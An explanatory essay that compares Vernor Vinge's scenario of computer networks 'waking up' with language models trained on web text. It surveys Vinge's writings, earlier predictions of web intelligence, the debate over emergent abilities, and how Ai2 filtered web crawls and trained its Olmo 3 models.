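# Are large language models the Internet waking up? Vinge's network scenario and models trained on web text

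## What did Vinge mean by a network waking up, and why compare language models with it?

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own. In one of the four ways he thought this might happen, large computer networks and their users "wake up" together. Nobody has reported a network doing so, but companies have trained language models on writing from the web. Some observers think these models come close to what Vinge described, except that their intelligence comes from what the network contains rather than how its parts connect. Whether the comparison holds depends on what Vinge meant, which was more specific than the phrase "the Internet wakes up" suggests.

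The Internet is the worldwide system of computer networks that exchange data under shared rules. The web, one of the things that run on it, consists of the pages people publish and the links between them. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Levine (2026), in *History of AI and Internet*, a mailing list discussion, described such a model as a function with billions or perhaps trillions of weights, and said he knew of no way to tell what it really is except by poking at it from the outside. These weights, or parameters, are numbers set by training. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this a very large number of times. Most models then get further training so that they answer questions and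 carry out tasks.

Vinge's standard for superhuman intelligence varied. His usual definition, which he gave at a conference on applied AI, was of creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension" (Vinge, 2010). He called their arrival the Technological Singularity because he thought people could not foresee what lay past it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that such events are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

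### The 1993 essay

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for most of his career. He was also a well-known novelist: Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) lists Hugo Awards, a leading prize in science fiction, for *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*. He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. It opens with four routes to superhuman intelligence:

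- People develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks "(and their associated users)" wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which the first three routes depend on. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

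Vinge put "wake up" in quotation marks and never defined it, though his other uses of the phrase help a little. In a world where the Singularity never arrives, he wrote, some hardware becomes very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up", and there is no runaway growth of intelligence. Waking therefore seems to mean reaching superhuman intelligence, with much faster progress afterwards. Vinge wrote about self-aware machines elsewhere in the essay, but he did not separately require that a network have experiences of its own.

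The bracketed words about users matter because Vinge later discusses networks under the heading of intelligence amplification, his name for making people smarter with the help of machines, as opposed to building a machine mind from nothing. He argued that every improvement in our ability to find information and pass it on is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He also thought amplification was probably the easier route, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

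He then proposed some projects, among them chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and local networks that would make a group of colleagues more effective than its members. The last project was to exploit the worldwide Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He wrote that progress there was the fastest of all and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. His evidence, and his working example of an intelligent network in 1993, was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web, where people answered one another's questions. Vinge thought that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the help that system administrators got from its "group mind".

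The best support for the comparison with language models is one sentence in this passage, where Vinge named four quantities that were all increasing: connectivity, bandwidth, "archive size" and computer speed. As they grew, he saw something like the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of all life on Earth as a data processor, repeated at a million times the speed and with millions of "humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)". Connectivity and bandwidth describe how the network's parts connect, while archive size describes how much the network holds. Vinge listed them without ranking them. But the intelligent parts in this picture are the people, who use the archive. Vinge did not suggest in the essay that anyone could make an archive itself intelligent.

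He was not very hopeful about it either. He had expected to find some clearly safer approaches in the discussion of amplification, but admitted that he had not. He wrote that even an Internet that wakes up along with all of mankind could look like a nightmare, and pointed to Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*.

### How the scenario changed after 1993

Vinge returned to the idea for about twenty years, wording it differently each time. In a talk to a futurist conference, Vinge (2005) asked whether the Internet itself might attain "unquestioned life and intelligence". The question doesn't mention the Internet's users, but the same talk described humanity as a whole as already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, which technology could enlist bit by bit. Vinge (2006), in *2020 Computing*, an essay for the journal *Nature*, called the Internet a "creativity machine" made up of a few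 hundred million computers, the communication system that connects them, and some millions of human beings.

Vinge gave his most exact version in 2008, in an article for IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity*, where he expanded his four routes to five scenarios. He kept artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification and biomedical improvement. The network route became the Internet Scenario, and he split off a fifth scenario, Digital Gaia, in which the tiny processors inside everyday objects form a superhuman network of their own. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced the definitions. In the Internet Scenario, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". The definition now includes databases, whereas in 1993 the archive appeared only in a later passage.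 The standard is now effectiveness, which an outsider could in principle measure.

Of his five scenarios, Vinge thought the pure Internet Scenario was the most likely to leave people arguing over whether the Singularity had happened at all, since there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. He was responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested in the same issue that people might not notice. Brooks described asking Peter Norvig, whom he called Google's chief scientist, at a 2007 meeting whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network. Brooks chose Google because he thought it probably had the largest network of computers on the planet. Norvig said it had seen nothing of the kind. His answer is old and covers only one company, but such checks are rare.

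By the 2010 talk, Vinge had renamed the scenario again, to "Computer Networks plus Humanity". He noted that the human side is limited to a few billion people, however good the networks become, while the machine side has much more room to grow. He also saw this route, along with intelligence amplification, as a reason to hope that "something like humanity" could guide further progress, a hope the 1993 essay had not attached to networks. Vinge (2011), speaking to librarians, said more specifically that networked humanity might steer progress along the other routes toward safe outcomes.

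Vinge gave his fullest account in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), a talk at a conference on the Singularity. He thought there was a good chance that humans plus the Internet would become superhuman before anything else did, and that this first mover, being "profoundly human", could then guide the rest. His examples were crowdsourcing projects, which give parts of a task to volunteers online. A protein-folding game had identified players without biological training who could see how proteins fold better than molecular biologists could. In other projects, volunteers finished analyzing a database in about 100 hours, when the organizers had expected it to take a year. In all these cases, people are part of the system and do their thinking while it runs. When an audience member asked how such a crowd would reduce the dangers of the other routes, Vinge admitted he was tempted to duck the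 question, then answered that the group mind was a tool for looking at more possibilities and remedies. This answer is thin, and he seems not to have developed the idea of guidance beyond a hope.

*time will tell*, 3:AM Magazine's interview with Vinge, calls this route the Internet trajectory and defines it in nearly the same way, as humanity and the Internet's nonhuman resources together becoming a superhuman being. Apart from the one phrase from 2005, Vinge's descriptions of this route consistently include the people.

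### Six tests

These texts yield six tests for anything proposed as the awakened network. Vinge never drew up such a list, and some of the tests are better supported than others.

| Test | Basis in Vinge's texts | Whose wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The intelligence comes from the network | The networks are what wakes (1993); connectivity, bandwidth, archive size and speed grow together | Inferred |
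| People are inside the entity | "and their associated users" (1993); "Computer Networks plus Humanity" (2010) | Vinge's |
| Nobody designs or runs the whole | The "anarchy" of the net's growth is evidence of its potential (1993) | Inferred |
| It is one entity | "a superhumanly intelligent entity" (1993) | Vinge's, but he varied it |
| It is superhuman | All versions | Vinge's, with a shifting standard |
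| Its arrival is unexpected | The precipitating event "will likely be unexpected" (1993) | Vinge's, but about the Singularity in general |

The first test rests on the inference that if a network wakes up, its intelligence presumably comes from the network itself. Vinge did not specify which feature of the network would produce that intelligence. A reader who stresses connectivity will expect it to depend on which machines and people communicate with each other. A reader who stresses the size of the archive could accept an intelligence that someone extracted from the stored text and ran on separate computers. The comparison with language models depends on this second reading, which Vinge's words allow but do not favor.

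The test that nobody designs or runs the whole network requires a larger inference from what Vinge wrote. He admired the disorder of the Internet's growth and thought it showed what the Internet could become, but he did not write that a network with an owner or a plan would fail to qualify. It seems fair to keep the test, because "waking up" makes much less sense as a description of something a firm has built to a specification. However, failing this test should count for less than failing the test about people.

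Vinge's own revision weakens the test of a single entity. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly altered version he published in *Whole Earth Review*, describes networks and their users waking up as superhumanly intelligent "entities". The plural suggests that his scenario allows for several awakened networks as well as one.

The difficulty with the superhuman test is deciding how high to set the bar. The 1993 essay separates weak superhumanity, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never produce one human insight. He also remarked that humanity as a whole is already wiser than any individual human, which sets a much lower bar. By that standard, the network and its users were superhuman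 before any language model existed, so the test would be uninformative. The useful definition is the one from 2010, which requires superiority in every intellectual and creative respect.

Vinge expected the Singularity to come as a surprise, whatever route led to it. He imagined it surprising researchers who were adjusting a model after a series of "catatonic" ones, which sounds more like an AI laboratory than a network. Applying the test of surprise to networks is reasonable, but it does little to distinguish one route from another.

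The last test, whether people are part of the intelligence, has the best support in the texts and matters most. Vinge later had hope for this route because human beings would be part of whatever woke up. An intelligence that came from the network but did not include its users would lack the feature that made him think this route could guide the others.

### Who has made the comparison

Language models can be seen as the network waking up. The Internet led people to put an enormous amount of what they know into a form that machines can read. For years, a search engine could only find a page of that writing and show it. Then companies trained models on the writing, and the models could explain, translate and write programs. On this view, the network became intelligent through models trained on its text.

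Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed this as a version of Vinge's scenario, but Gregory Stock has come close with a related idea. In 2005, Vinge cited Stock's *Metaman* (1993) beside his question about a living Internet. Vinge (2010), in a different talk from the one on Computer Networks plus Humanity, cited the book again when describing mass participation online as a kind of "over-creature". Stock and Stock (2023), in *Large Language Models*, called the models portals to the noosphere, an older term for the sphere of human thought around the planet. The abstract of their talk describes a planetary superorganism that has just made a dramatic leap in its ability to draw creative output from accumulated human knowledge, and a thinning membrane between the individual mind and the global mind.

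Stock's account is close to Vinge's later versions in one respect, because people remain part of the larger being. But in Stock's account the models are conduits for collective intelligence, and the superorganism existed before them. This is a weaker claim than saying the models are the network's awakened mind, and the abstract does not mention Vinge.

Peter Russell wrote *The Global Brain* about forty years before ChatGPT, when computer networking was in its early stages. The phrase has since come to mean that people and machines on the Internet form one planetary system for processing information. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Russell wrote in *An Intelligent Global Brain* that the networks had become as complex as the human brain and had very efficient search, but held "just data". Artificial intelligence, he wrote, was now adding a whole new dimension. His main point is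 the step from stored information to intelligence, and the title suggests that he saw the new systems as making the global brain intelligent.

Russell was cautious about the model itself, though. He wrote that ChatGPT does not "know" anything and works by finding the likeliest continuation of a group of words. He also mistakenly pictured it searching its data for the answer. A trained model can answer from its parameters without consulting the text it learned from. Like Stock, he did not mention Vinge. The philosopher Susan Schneider also writes about a global brain, but Schneider (2024) describes people becoming nodes in a network of AI services. Her claim is about how people use the models, not where the models' ability came from.

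Vinge lived until March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but he appears to have left no public comment on language models. His list of talks and essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, has no dated entry after 2013. Mark Pesce, who interviewed him about the Singularity for a podcast in 2019, described the conversation as one of Vinge's last.

### The objection that language models belong to another route

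Language models seem to fit the first item on Vinge's list, which was artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense of machines that researchers build. A company that trains a language model chooses the text, designs the program, pays for the computers and decides when to stop training. This also fits what Vinge wrote in 2008 about a very fast Singularity, which he thought would probably be "the result of intentional research", perhaps by a group trying out different settings of a general theory.

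The way Vinge sorted his examples supports the objection. In 1993 he mentioned neural nets, the family of programs that includes language models, alongside artificial intelligence. In 2010 he discussed computer translation under artificial intelligence rather than Computer Networks plus Humanity. His 2011 talk to librarians supports the objection more strongly. He imagined turning all human writing older than about seventy years into one well-organized body of text, and remarked that many of the hopes for classical AI depended on bodies of text no larger than that. His example was Google's translation program, which had used the United Nations' parallel texts, the same documents in several languages. A program that gets its ability from a large stock of human writing is the closest thing to a language model in any of these talks, and Vinge counted it among the hopes for AI.

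Vinge did not keep the routes strictly apart. In 2008 he expected the Singularity to come from some combination of them, and in 2010 and 2011 he described them as "concurrent and interacting". A defender of the comparison can therefore cite a model built by an AI company from the Internet's archive as a good example of two routes meeting. This supports the comparison only a little, because an AI project that takes its raw material from the Internet is still an AI project. The comparison also complicates Vinge's hope in 2011 that people and their networks would guide artificial intelligence toward safety. If the models are themselves the awakened network, the network would itself need guidance.

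Language models therefore fall under the first route in Vinge's classification. Being trained on text from the web is not enough to put them under the second. They would belong there only if the web's text supplied most of what they can do, and the researchers were closer to collecting an intelligence than to constructing one.

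## Did anyone expect intelligence to come from the web's text?

Vinge expected the Singularity to come as a surprise, and language models did surprise many people, but researchers and writers had been predicting some kind of intelligence from the Internet for decades. Some thought a mind would form out of the links and traffic between computers, while others thought machines would learn from the text people had stored. The second group came much closer, although most expected something narrower than language models.

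### A mind made of links

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay apparently written around 1996, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted a "global Web mind" within a couple of decades. He compared a web page that carries a program to a neuron, and a link between pages to a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another. He expected the programs to interact until the whole web showed memory and thought that nobody had programmed into any part of it. He did not expect this from just any collection of programs, because wiring pieces of cortex together at random would not produce a working brain either. He therefore proposed software to organize the web according to his own theory of mind.

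Goertzel chose the web mainly for its computing power. No single computer of the time had enough, and he thought it pointless to build one specially. If someone spent three years building a machine from 100,000 of the best chips of 1996, 25,000 new chips could match it by the time it was finished. On the web, people would keep the hardware up to date by buying new computers. Companies instead train language models on specialized chips in their own data centers, and replace the chips when they age. Goertzel thought a single program living on the web might become truly intelligent in the long run, but he expected the web as a whole to do so first.

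In 2008, Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, tried to state the idea in a form that evidence could refute. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, he proposed that all the computing devices connected online form a superorganism, an organism made of smaller ones, such as a bee colony. He described four levels of it, which he also considered stages of growth, and made a prediction for each.

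| Level | Kelly's prediction |
| --- | --- |
| I. A manufactured superorganism | It keeps growing, its data flows follow daily patterns of use, and its energy use per kilogram approaches that of a living thing |
| II. Autonomous | Within a decade, traffic shows more patterns that look alike at every scale, more stabilizing feedback, and more self-management |
| III. Autonomous and smart | It learns more languages, answers more questions, anticipates more of what people do, handles more money and becomes harder to turn off |
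| IV. Autonomous and conscious | It develops a map of itself that helps to control it, and a sense of what is other than itself |

Kelly suspected that the network had passed the first two levels and was entering the third. Much of what he predicted for the third has happened, but it is weak evidence for a superorganism, because Google and Amazon, his main examples, had commercial reasons to add languages and improve their answers whether or not one existed. His evidence for the fourth level was even weaker. He cited an analysis of some 300 million packets, the small units in which data crosses the Internet. About 5% of the malformed packets had no known origin. He suggested that such a packet might be a signal the network had created itself, but unexplained errors seem more likely.

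Kelly's account of where the smartness came from has aged better. He wrote that Google had learned to spell from people who spelled correctly, and he called this kind of intelligence "extracted from billions of humans", half humanity and half computer chip. In this account, the intelligence comes from what people write and click on and has little to do with how the machines are wired together.

### A machine that reads

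The idea of gathering all human knowledge in one place is older than electronic computers. H. G. Wells (1937) proposed an index to everything people know in *World Brain*, an essay he wrote for a new French encyclopaedia and included in his book of the same title (1938). A large staff would keep the index up to date, and microfilm copies of the documents themselves would accompany it. He hoped this "planetary memory" would lead to world peace by giving people a common understanding. Wells was right that the archive would become easy to copy and to reach from anywhere. But in his plan people would do all the reading, and no machine would learn anything.

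In *Turing's Cathedral*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2005) credited Wells with foreseeing the distributed intelligence of the web. This was generous, since Wells's plan was in practice for a library. Dyson's account of his visit to Google in October 2005 is more relevant. The company was scanning library books on a large scale, and publishers were suing it. One of his hosts told him that people were not the intended readers: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson did not name the host, and the comment was a remark after a talk, not a company plan. It also concerned books, not web pages. Still, it was a very plain early statement of the idea, and it came from inside a company that went on to build language models. Dyson himself expected something closer to Goertzel's picture, in which people's searches would map the digital world and programs would then move in and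 deal directly with one another.

The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, came with an argument that a program might become intelligent by learning from text alone. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter pays contestants to compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia, originally 100 megabytes and now a gigabyte, without losing any of it. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, so the size of the compressed file reflects how good the predictions are. According to the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, compressing data means finding regularities in it, and the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia should therefore "understand" all human knowledge.

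Matt Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, made the argument more exact. Mahoney, whose own program set the baseline for the prize, imagined a machine that can compute P(s), the probability that a person would produce any given string of text s. Someone asks it a question q. For each possible answer a, the machine can work out

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

which is the probability of the question followed by that answer, divided by the probability of the question alone. If it picks its answers with these probabilities, it will say "blue" when asked the color of the sky about as often as a person would. A judge who knew only the text could not tell the two apart. The argument assumes a perfect P, which nobody has, and it makes the machine only as good as the people it predicts. But it is very close to how a language model answers a question, by continuing it with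 probable text, and Mahoney set it out thirteen years before GPT-2.

He was less sure that anyone could build such a machine. He called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabeled text alone, meaning text without added notes or correct answers. He leaned toward yes, because a blind person who has been told the color of the sky can answer questions about it. Mahoney argued against using more than a gigabyte of text, roughly the amount of language a person takes in over a lifetime, partly because a program with a much larger collection could get by on counting phrases without learning grammar or meaning. He did not foresee the scale of GPT-2, which learned from about 40 times as much text, or of later models, which learned from far more.

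The prize seems to have contributed little to those models. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, finds almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after 20 years. The rules count the size of the program along with the compressed file, which stops contestants from storing the text in the program but also rules out large models. If a model adds a terabyte and saves a hundredth of a bit on each byte of text, it would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings equaled its size, and the contest uses only one gigabyte. By September 2024 the winners had compressed that gigabyte to about 111 megabytes.

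Researchers at Google were coming to the opposite view of scale. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) advised their colleagues to "follow the data" and to choose methods that can learn from unlabeled text, because there is so much more of it than labeled text. They thought it too expensive to have people label web pages with their meanings, and wanted programs to learn the meanings instead. Announcing the paper, Pereira (2009) argued against trying to write "extremely elegant theories" of language. Two years earlier, Norvig had told Rodney Brooks that Google had noticed nothing unexpected emerging from its network. He evidently saw more promise in the text than in the machines that held it. But the three were mostly writing about particular jobs such as translation and speech recognition, and they did not predict that one program would learn to do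 many jobs at once.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the waking Internet in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using Vinge's essay as his source. organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* includes the best-known sentence, in which a web-based system has every resource it needs except "one crucial ingredient" and might "blaze up with superintelligence" once that is added. Bostrom never said that the ingredient would be neural networks trained on text, or named it at all. He was thinking of years of engineering on search, data formats and software agents, after which the web itself might become superintelligent. He added that this scenario would merge with ordinary AI research.

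Elsewhere in the book Bostrom did imagine a machine becoming superintelligent by reading. It would first learn to read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, by a method he didn't specify, and then master the Library of Congress within weeks. The order was reversed for language models, which learned to read by being trained on a huge body of text.

### What surprised the researchers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the text of several million web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how it performed on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. It answered questions about a passage, and it produced rough summaries when the researchers put "TL;DR:", the web's usual label for a short version, after an article. It also translated a little between French and English. The translations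 were bad, but the researchers wrote that they were surprised it could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

The OpenAI researchers who built GPT-2 were looking for the general result, that a model could learn tasks from web text, so it didn't surprise them. They hypothesized that a large enough model would pick up tasks because people on the web demonstrate them all the time, for instance by quoting a French phrase and then giving the English.

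GPT-3 followed in 2020, with a similar design and about a hundred times as many parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. The second-largest model they tested, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition right only about half the time, while the largest, with 175 billion, was almost always right. They searched the training text for their three-digit test problems and found very few, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the correct answers.

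### Sudden abilities, or coarse scoring?

Results like these led Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) to define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Goertzel had expected intelligent systems to show similar "threshold effects", with some processes becoming vastly more efficient above a certain size.

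Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps mostly come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The expected score is then p to the tenth power. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement looks sudden on a chart. When the researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

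This explains a lot of the charts, but probably not all of them. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality, then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. A practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a user will notice when a model starts getting whole sums right.

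Work from 2025 suggests that each side had part of the answer. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks the models either learned the skill or failed to, with few in between, and the share that learned it rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size, as companies usually do with their largest, could therefore see a real jump even though the odds of learning the skill had risen gradually. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, objected to the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, it means that a system has become organized in a way that allows a simpler description of it, and a jump in a test score does not show that this has happened.

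The dispute has limited bearing on what people expected, because even a gradual change can surprise everyone. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that researchers could forecast quite accurately how well a larger model would predict text, but not which tasks it would be able to do as a result.

### "We were just tweaking some parameters"

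That is fairly close to the surprise Vinge imagined in 1993 for researchers adjusting their "catatonic" models. OpenAI's step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was largely an increase in size, and some of the new abilities surprised its makers. But GPT-2 was hardly catatonic, since it could already do many of the same tasks badly, and OpenAI built a larger model because it expected a better one. Vinge also described the start of a runaway that he thought would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might leave people in a "Post-Human era" within a month or two. GPT-3 started nothing that fast. Language models therefore only partly pass the test of unexpected arrival, because the general direction was expected even though the specific abilities were not.

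Mahoney and Hutter probably deserve the most credit for seeing the direction early. They said what the machine should be trained to do and why that might produce general ability, and Mahoney explained how it would answer questions. But they were badly wrong about how much text it would take. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira were right about the amount of text but had more modest hopes for it. None of them described the result as the Internet waking up. Writers who did use such language, including Goertzel and Kelly, focused mostly on the Internet's connections.

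## How does the web's text become a language model?

Engineers download copies of billions of web pages, discard most of them, and train a program to predict the text that remains. Whatever a language model gets from the web comes through this process, so the comparison with Vinge's scenario depends on the details. The leading companies mostly keep those details secret, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, publishes its training text and code along with its models.

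Ai2's Olmo 3 models from late 2025, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, are a better example than the five models it released on November 30, 2026, the largest of which has only 2.7 billion (*Introducing Olmicro*). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports how many documents were left after each step. Ai2 was still working on the next generation in October 2026, according to *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026). The published Olmo 3 recipe also seems to be complete. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers used it to train the smaller model again from scratch and matched the original on held-out tests.

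### From crawled pages to training text

The process starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each page it finds. Ai2 used 104 archives from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and gives the results away. The archives covered mid-2013 to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Each document is a copy of a page saved on one visit, so a page saved ten times counts as ten documents.

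Each page arrives as HTML, a code that mixes the words with instructions for layout, menus and links. An extraction program keeps the main text and drops nearly everything else, including the links' addresses.

The documents are then filtered, mostly by simple rules. The rules on length removed the most, about 40% of all documents. Another 22% had too many symbols or too few letters, and 13% contained too much repetition. Smaller shares came from blocked addresses or consisted largely of phrases like "items in cart". A language detector then removed documents that did not appear to be in English. These were only 2.4% of the original total, probably because the earlier rules had already removed most pages in other languages. Filtering cost about $11,300 in rented computer time.

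Much less web text is available for training a model in a less common language. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a mainly German model small enough to run on a phone. Its builders started with 2.3 billion crawled documents, of which 0.83% passed the language check and 0.16% passed all the filters.

Ettinger and colleagues then removed duplicates from the English text in three passes. In the first, a program computed a short fingerprint of each document's text and kept one document for each fingerprint. The second pass looked for near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers. For this, the program broke each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and compared the sets of runs. If A and B are the sets for two documents, their similarity is

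J(A, B) = (number of runs in both A and B) / (number of runs in either),

and the program aimed to find pairs that scored 0.8 or more. The last pass removed long passages that kept recurring inside otherwise different documents, which amounted to 14% of the remaining text.

| Stage | Web documents left | Share of the crawl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crawled copies of pages | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After filtering | 38.7 billion | 15% |
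| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Used in pretraining | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

About one in 80 crawled documents therefore contributed to the model. Ai2 discarded less of the web's content than this ratio suggests, because many of the discarded documents were duplicates of pages it kept. But the filters alone removed 85% of the documents before deduplication.

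The last cut in the table, from 9.7 to 3.15 billion, reflects choices about what the model should learn. Ai2 sorted the documents into 24 topics and gave each one a quality score. The program that assigned the scores had learned from examples. The good ones were conversations with chatbots and explanations that people had written for a Reddit forum, and the bad ones were a sample of ordinary web text. High quality here means roughly that a page reads like a helpful answer. Other builders have selected pages by links or readers' votes.

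The researchers decided how much of each topic to include by training many tiny models on different mixtures, testing them, and fitting a formula that predicted which mixture would do best. That mixture had far more science, mathematics and software development than the web does. They left out the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

Although nobody planned what people would write on the web, engineers used experiments to decide which parts of it the model would learn from, and how often. This much selection makes it harder to say that the web woke up by itself.

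The finished corpus had 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. Most of the remainder was mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Wikipedia, which the Hutter Prize used as its sample of human knowledge, and its sister site Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

### Predicting the next token

A model works with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. To make the list, engineers usually start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly join the pair that most often occurs side by side. Common words become one token, while rare words take several. Olmo 3's tokenizer is based on one of OpenAI's and has about 100,000 entries.

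Pretraining consists of one task, repeated over the whole corpus: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token in the list as the possible next one. Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", and suppose each word is one token. The model sees "The" and has to spread its probability over everything that might follow, then sees "The kettle", and so on. The loss for each token is minus log2 of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With some made-up probabilities, the sentence works out like this:

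| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss, −log2 of the probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| began | 1/16 | 4 |
| to | 1/2 | 1 |
| whistle | 1/4 | 2 |

The loss for a whole text is the average of these numbers. For T predicted tokens, where p1 is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p2 to the second, and so on,

L = −(log2 p1 + log2 p2 + … + log2 pT) / T.

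The loss in this example is 17/4, or 4.25 bits per token. It would be zero for a model that was certain of every token and always right, and about 16.6 bits for one that gave all 100,000 tokens the same probability.

For the larger Olmo 3 model, the training program adjusted the parameters after every batch of about 8 million tokens, roughly 650,000 times. Pretraining and the two short stages that followed took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 specialized chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost, including the later training that turned the model into an assistant, at $2.75 million, based on a price of $2 per chip per hour.

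Facts, grammar and reasoning matter in this task only because they help with prediction. A model that has learned something about kettles will give "whistle" a higher probability, and a model that can add will better predict the last line of a worked sum.

### Why a lower loss means a shorter file

The loss is in bits because it is also the length of a code. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model, and the sender wants to transmit the sentence about the kettle. If they agreed on a fixed number for each of the 100,000 possible tokens, each number would take 17 bits, and the four tokens after "The" would take 68 bits.

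They can do much better with a method called arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible next tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. "Kettle" gets a slice 1/1,024 wide. The sender then divides this slice in the same way among the tokens that might follow "The kettle", and picks the slice for "began", which is 1/16 of it. By the end of the sentence, the width of the remaining slice is

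1/1,024 × 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/131,072 = 2^−17.

The sender identifies the sentence by sending a number inside that slice. For a slice of width 2^−17, this takes about 17 bits, with one or two extra for the whole message. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and reads off the tokens one by one. The sum of the losses was also 17, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Halving the probability of a correct token always adds one bit to the file, so training a model to lower its loss also trains it to compress the text.

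Different tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths, so losses per token are hard to compare between models. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used bits per byte in many of their tests, dividing the total loss by the text's size in bytes. The best Hutter Prize entry comes to about 0.9 bits per byte, counting the size of the program itself.

The receiver can recover the exact sentence, but only with both the model and the 17 bits. Someone with only the model can produce likely sentences about kettles but cannot tell which one the sender meant.

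### What more parameters and more text achieve

Builders can predict the loss before they train a large model. The usual formula, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to hundreds of training runs in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss on new text of the same kind as the corpus, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are positive numbers that researchers estimate from smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because people do not write predictably. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and A and a determine its size and how fast it shrinks as N grows. The third term is the extra loss from having too little text, and B and b determine its size and how fast it shrinks as D grows.

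The formula predicts steady but slow improvement. If b is 0.3, which is close to published estimates, doubling the text cuts the third term by about 19%, and halving that term takes about ten times as much text. More text cannot make up for a model that is too small, since the loss never drops below E + A/N^a. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so builders use the formula to decide how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and text.

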